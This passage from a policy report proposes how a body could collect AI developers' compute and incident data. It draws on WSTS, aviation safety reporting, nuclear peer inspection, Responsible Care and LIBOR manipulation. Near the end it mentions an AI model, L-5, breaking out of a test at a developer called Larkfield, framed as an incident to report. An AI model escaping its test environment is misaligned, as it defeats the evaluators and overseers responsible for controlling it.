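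Members must be free to leave, but only after a notice period. Without one, a company could resign in the week before an embarrassing figure was due. Requiring four quarters' notice, with the company still submitting data throughout, would remove most of the advantage of doing so. The agreement should say in advance that the body will announce the departure and keep the company's past figures in the totals already published, and that it may use outside estimates for the company afterwards. A rule that stopped all reports whenever a member left would deter resignations more strongly, but it would also let one company end the data series for everybody.

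### Small, open-weight and Chinese developers

The Index found that small developers are often the most willing to report. The body could let them file a one-page return with their training compute and total chips, charge them little or nothing, and reserve a board seat for them. This would partly answer the complaint that large companies write rules for everyone else, but it wouldn't change industry totals much because small developers contribute the least to them.

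Developers that release their models' weights have a different difficulty. They don't know how much people use a model once anyone can download and run it. Even IBM and Writer, the two most open companies on compute, told Wan and colleagues that they lacked usage information from businesses that deploy their models. The Index often gives a company credit for saying that it doesn't have a figure and naming the organisation that does. A compute return should allow the same answer rather than record the missing figure as zero, which would make a popular open model look unused. The body could then ask the cloud companies that run the model.

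Wan and colleagues name five Chinese companies among those they contacted (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Baidu), and none of them sent a report. Yet DeepSeek had published more about its compute than any American developer except IBM and Writer. It may be less reluctant to describe a finished training run than to answer an American questionnaire. A US-based reporting body would also be asking Chinese companies to list chips subject to American export controls, and the companies could reasonably expect the US government to take an interest in the answers. The body could start by inviting them to report only the training compute of released models. A separate Chinese body that used the same definitions and exchanged only totals with the US one might work later, though each side would have to trust the other's auditors.

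### What a legal duty would add

A law requiring developers to report would end the free-rider problem within the country that passed it. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia all declined to take part in the Index, but a law could require them to report. It could also protect the data against lawsuits, which a private body can't do by contract. Companies do seem to meet basic, widely shared expectations. Every developer in the Index published its terms of use and a policy on prohibited uses. Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored 11 points higher on average than the others, but the code came out too late to explain the difference. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

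Australia's planned law, like most existing statutes, concentrates on safety. In November 2026 the government said it would legislate for rapid incident reports, independent evaluation and published safety frameworks, with a new regulator and significant penalties. In the announcement, it didn't mention compute figures or say which companies the law would cover.

Penalties could also make developers more likely to drop tests that might bring trouble, a problem Mulani and Whittlestone raised. Near misses are especially easy to leave unreported, because nobody outside the company would hear of them. The Australian review recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. But Piper Alderman points out that the government's announcement did not promise to limit how officials could use what companies tell them.

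Developers are less likely to stop tracking training compute and chip stocks because they have to report them, since they can't run their business without counting their chips. Legislators could therefore make reporting these basic quantities compulsory and leave near misses and newer measures, such as research automation, to a voluntary scheme that limits how officials can use the reports. They should require the figures without writing the counting rules into the statute, because a formula that suits today's training methods may miss much of the compute a few years later.

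## What reporting schemes in other industries show

Other industries have run voluntary reporting schemes for decades, with very different results. Five are useful comparisons for AI. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) pools data on chip sales, and the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. Nuclear plant operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Chemical companies grade themselves under the Responsible Care programme. LIBOR, an interest rate based on banks' daily estimates of their own borrowing costs, became the subject of a major banking scandal.

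### Chip sales without the largest chip companies

WSTS, a non-profit founded in 1986, is the closest of the five to a compute survey. Its members report their monthly revenue for more than 150 products in four world regions. According to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*, a company that reports on time receives the combined figures in return. Companies outside the industry must buy a subscription. WSTS's *Membership* lists 2025 fees of $450 to $26,000 for full members, which is trivial for a large chipmaker, and states that members can leave whenever they like.

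Members of World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) send their figures to outside collection agents, which follow accountants' standards. The agents look for gaps, inconsistencies and implausible numbers and ask the company about them, according to WSTS's *Partners*. They then combine the figures, and WSTS never receives any one member's revenue, according to its *Information Management*. Members had until October 13, 2026 to submit September's sales, and WSTS scheduled the report for October 30, 17 days after that deadline.

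The scheme suffered most when its largest members left. AMD dropped out in late 2011, and Intel had followed by February 2012, saying only that WSTS was no longer a fit. EE Times' *Intel, AMD pull out of WSTS* reports that some analysts thought the data had lost their value to Intel once AMD, its only serious rival in PC processors, stopped contributing. The two companies made about 90% of microprocessors, and one market researcher said that microprocessor figures without them would be "pure guessing". ChannelBiz (2012) reported growing doubts about the industry total as well.

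The industry association closed a sister survey of factory capacity after two Taiwanese manufacturers left it. TSMC left in 2011 because it considered detailed capacity figures to be trade secrets. UMC then left because it would have been the only Taiwanese contract manufacturer still reporting, which its spokesman called "a data pool of one". The survey's coverage had fallen from 88% of world capacity in the 1990s to 57%, according to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012).

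WSTS carried on by estimating the sales of companies that don't report. In March 2026, WSTS's *Member Companies* listed 49 members. Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, Broadcom, Apple and MediaTek were not among them, although together they had about 40% of the market in 2025, according to Gartner (2026). WSTS's calendar marks the days when five of those seven publish their results, apparently so that WSTS can update its estimates.

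The totals still look reasonable. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) gives a total within 0.3% of Gartner's first figure for the year, $793 billion, and within 2% of Gartner's later figure of $809 billion, according to IT-Online's *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year* (2026). The growth rates differ more, at 26% for WSTS and 21% for Gartner, because their totals for 2024 were about 4% apart. The two counts are also not fully independent, since both probably rely on the same published accounts for the largest companies.

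WSTS also pools its members' forecasts, which have been much less reliable than its sales figures. In mid-2025, WSTS (2025) forecast sales of $760.7 billion for 2026. Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) reports that by December 2026 WSTS had raised its forecast to $1,803 billion, mainly because of memory chips. Errors of that size can occur even when every member reports honestly, so a body that collected AI developers' planned chip deliveries would have to keep them separate from its figures for chips already running.

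### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but it had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines, according to NASA (2021). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 so that such warnings could be shared across airlines.

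Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report a mistake or a hazard. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, which keeps the reports away from the agency that disciplines pilots. In return for a report, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
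- The person reported within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports as evidence for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes, according to NASA (2016).

Two ASRS analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the sender to clarify it. Staff then remove all identifying details and destroy the original. They don't investigate whether the account is true. If it describes a hazard, they alert an organisation that can look into it, because ASRS has no power to correct hazards itself.

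NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 2,068,784 reports and 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, or one alert for about every 278 reports. One alert in 2023 led the FAA to find that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern. AOPA, a pilots' association, credits ASRS with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight such as take-off and landing. These examples are good evidence that the reports uncover real hazards, but they don't show how many accidents the reports have prevented, since aviation became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

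The number of reports filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a poor measure of danger. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns against treating the reports as a statistically valid sample. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the FAA and NASA evaluated the system's alerts and found room for improvement, but the promises of confidentiality made to reporters limited what could change.

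### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 convinced American nuclear utilities that an accident at one company could ruin all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US operator belongs to it. Operators send INPO performance data and accounts of unusual events. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5.

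INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of the other operators but not with the public, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. INPO has also voluntarily given reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep such reports confidential, partly because companies might otherwise stop providing them.

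Peer pressure didn't always work without the regulator. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a blunt letter to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close a plant.

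The industry's record improved greatly after INPO began work. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and every operator joined INPO, which left no non-members for comparison.

The inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure coolant. The damage had developed over several years despite peer reviews and government inspections. The owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

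### Responsible Care's members and their pollution

American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main US trade association required all its members to take part. The program's codes set out about 100 management practices, covering subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Each company graded its own progress, and nobody outside the company had to check the grades. Companies reported to the association, which published only industry-wide results.

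Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that plants must report by law, whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary scheme. Their sample covered about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how much a plant of a given size and industry would be expected to emit, because large plants usually pollute more than small ones and some products are dirtier than others. If a plant was expected to emit 100 units and emitted 130, it counted as dirtier than expected. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

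Companies that joined tended to be more polluting than others in their line of business. The whole industry became cleaner during the period, but King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped this up, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They attributed the result to the lack of sanctions. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, and the association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

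Later research partly supports them. Using data from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study they found that participation cut accidents by roughly 70%. The difference may be because a company bears much of the loss from an explosion at its own plant, while its pollution mostly harms other people. The association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s, after the period the pollution studies covered, so their results may not apply to the programme today.

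### How banks could move LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set payments on hundreds of trillions of dollars of loans and other contracts. Each working day, the banks on a panel told the British Bankers' Association, through a data company, what rate they thought they would have to pay for a loan just before 11 a.m. They could submit a rate without having taken out such a loan.

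For the dollar rate, the panel long had 16 banks. The data company discarded the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. With eight banks, the same rule discards two answers at each end and averages the middle four:

| | Submissions, from lowest to highest (%) | Middle four | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks are honest | 2.90, 2.95, 3.00, 3.02, 3.04, 3.06, 3.10, 3.20 | 3.00, 3.02, 3.04, 3.06 | 3.0300% |
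| The bank at 3.06 submits 2.80 | 2.80, 2.90, 2.95, 3.00, 3.02, 3.04, 3.10, 3.20 | 2.95, 3.00, 3.02, 3.04 | 3.0025% |
| The bank at 3.20 submits 3.05 | 2.90, 2.95, 3.00, 3.02, 3.04, 3.05, 3.06, 3.10 | 3.00, 3.02, 3.04, 3.05 | 3.0275% |

In the second row, the rule throws out the false answer of 2.80, but LIBOR still falls by 0.0275 percentage points because the lie pushes an honest 2.95 into the middle group. On $10 billion of contracts that pay three months' interest, this drop is worth about $690,000. Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who made the submissions for small changes like this, and sometimes enlisted other banks.

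The bank in the third row has a different motive. It pays 3.20% because lenders think it may be in trouble. LIBOR's administrator published each bank's answer under the bank's name on the same day, so an honest answer would have revealed the problem. By submitting 3.05%, the bank hides the problem while barely changing LIBOR. Many banks had this motive in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. If all eight banks had understated their costs by 0.3 percentage points, LIBOR would have been 0.3 points too low, and discarding the extremes would not have corrected it.

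The evidence that banks had misreported their borrowing costs for Libor came from outside the scheme. In spring 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' submissions with the price of insuring their debts against default, and found that some banks reported lower borrowing costs than that price implied. A Barclays employee also told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank's submissions weren't honest. Regulators later obtained emails and chat messages in which traders asked for particular rates. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million in penalties, and other banks paid much more in total.

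Even then, individual lies were hard to prove. A US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders in 2022 because prosecutors hadn't proved that the bank would have been unable to borrow at the rates it submitted.

British authorities put LIBOR under regulation in 2013 and had the administrator delay publication of each bank's answers by three months. That removed some of the reason to lie, but banks made too few of the loans LIBOR was meant to measure to support the rate with real transactions. The panel of banks reporting dollar rates closed in June 2023. The main replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is calculated from more than $1 trillion a day in actual overnight loans. It is much harder to manipulate, but because those loans are backed by US government debt, the rate, unlike LIBOR, shows little about how risky lenders think banks are.

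### Conditions for reliable reports

The entries for Responsible Care and LIBOR describe the schemes before their reforms, and the ratings in the third column are judgements.

| Scheme | Number of reporters | Gain from lying | Independent checks | Sanctions | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSTS | 49 companies | Small | Accountants query odd figures; many members publish accounts | Late reporters lose the combined report | None |
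| ASRS | Individuals, who filed over 106,000 reports in 2023 | Small, except for someone disguising a deliberate violation | Little checking of the report; others may investigate the hazard | Loss of the waiver | FAA |
| INPO | Every US nuclear operator, a few dozen companies | Moderate | Inspections by staff and peers | Bad grades, higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives | NRC |
| Responsible Care | Under 200 companies | Moderate | None required | Expulsion, which nobody faced | None for the programme itself |
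| LIBOR | 16 banks for the dollar rate | Very large | None | None in practice | None |

Reports were most reliable when the reporter had little to gain by lying. A chipmaker that overstates its sales in its reports to WSTS changes a total that doesn't name it, and it risks contradicting its own accounts. A LIBOR trader could profit from a false rate the same day. Reports were also more reliable when they could be checked against evidence the reporter didn't control. WSTS could use published accounts and INPO could visit plants, while LIBOR and the early Responsible Care had no similar check built in.

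Participants also needed to benefit from reporting. Members of World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) receive market data, pilots receive some protection from penalties, and nuclear operators learn from one another's mistakes. Intel's departure from WSTS suggests that members leave when they no longer benefit.

Confidentiality has a more mixed record. It encouraged candour in ASRS and INPO, and without it, weak banks had a reason to lie. But Responsible Care kept companies' grades private, which made it easier for poor performers to go unnoticed. If a scheme keeps individual figures from the public, someone else needs to inspect them.

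Four other lessons rest on one case only:

- Immunity for honest mistakes encourages people to report them (ASRS).
- Pressure from other companies and an insurer can replace some formal penalties (INPO).
- A survey can survive the loss of its largest members if they publish similar figures elsewhere (WSTS).
- Replacing opinions with records of transactions can rescue a corrupted measure, at the price of measuring something slightly different (LIBOR).

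These cases can't show which condition mattered most, because they differ in many ways. The role of a regulator is especially uncertain, since ASRS and INPO both had a strong regulator's backing but WSTS has worked without one.

### How far AI developers resemble them

Compute reporting has most in common with WSTS, since chips are countable and suppliers keep invoices. But WSTS collects past sales, while a compute survey would cover capacity, which TSMC refused to disclose. Losing a large member would also do more damage to a compute survey, because WSTS can estimate Nvidia's sales from its published results, but Google publishes nothing comparable about Google DeepMind's chips. With only about five large developers, each departure would also leave the others' data more exposed, which was not a problem for Boston's wage survey of 114 employers.

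ASRS is the better model for reporting incidents. An engineer at Larkfield who saw L-5 break out of a test could report it as a pilot reports a near miss. However, removing the company's name does little to hide its identity when only five companies could have had the incident, and the US has no AI regulator that could waive penalties as the FAA does. Reporting also protects pilots from punishment, whereas an engineer might be fired for it.

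Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and an accident at one affects the others. But most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could walk around another's control room without threatening its sales. The same is hardly true of Fenwick's engineers at Larkfield. Reactors also change slowly enough for inspectors to use much the same standards from one visit to the next, whereas a test of AI models may stop being informative within months. The embedded evaluators described earlier avoid exposing developers' secrets to rivals, but no agency with the NRC's power over reactors backs up their findings.

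Responsible Care in its early years looks most like the AI companies' 2023 commitments to the White House, since neither had outside checks. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises because a law already required both members and non-members to report their emissions. No comparable database exists for AI capabilities or internal use. A voluntary scheme for AI could therefore fail as Responsible Care did, and researchers might not have the data to show it.

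LIBOR is the closest match for surveys of research automation. The employees Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 had to judge something that hadn't happened, much as LIBOR's panel banks had to estimate interest rates for loans they hadn't taken out. If such answers decided whether a company had to pause, a wrong answer could be worth billions of dollars to that company.

A reporting body could follow LIBOR's successor and rely on records, such as the chip-hours that AI agents use. Those records would be easier to check, but heavy use of agents doesn't prove that research has sped up, and no sale or loan would reveal the true figure. LIBOR's averaging rule, which discarded the highest and lowest figures, would be a poor substitute for better evidence. If one company jumped ahead of four others, that rule could hide the jump completely, while an ordinary average would rise a little.
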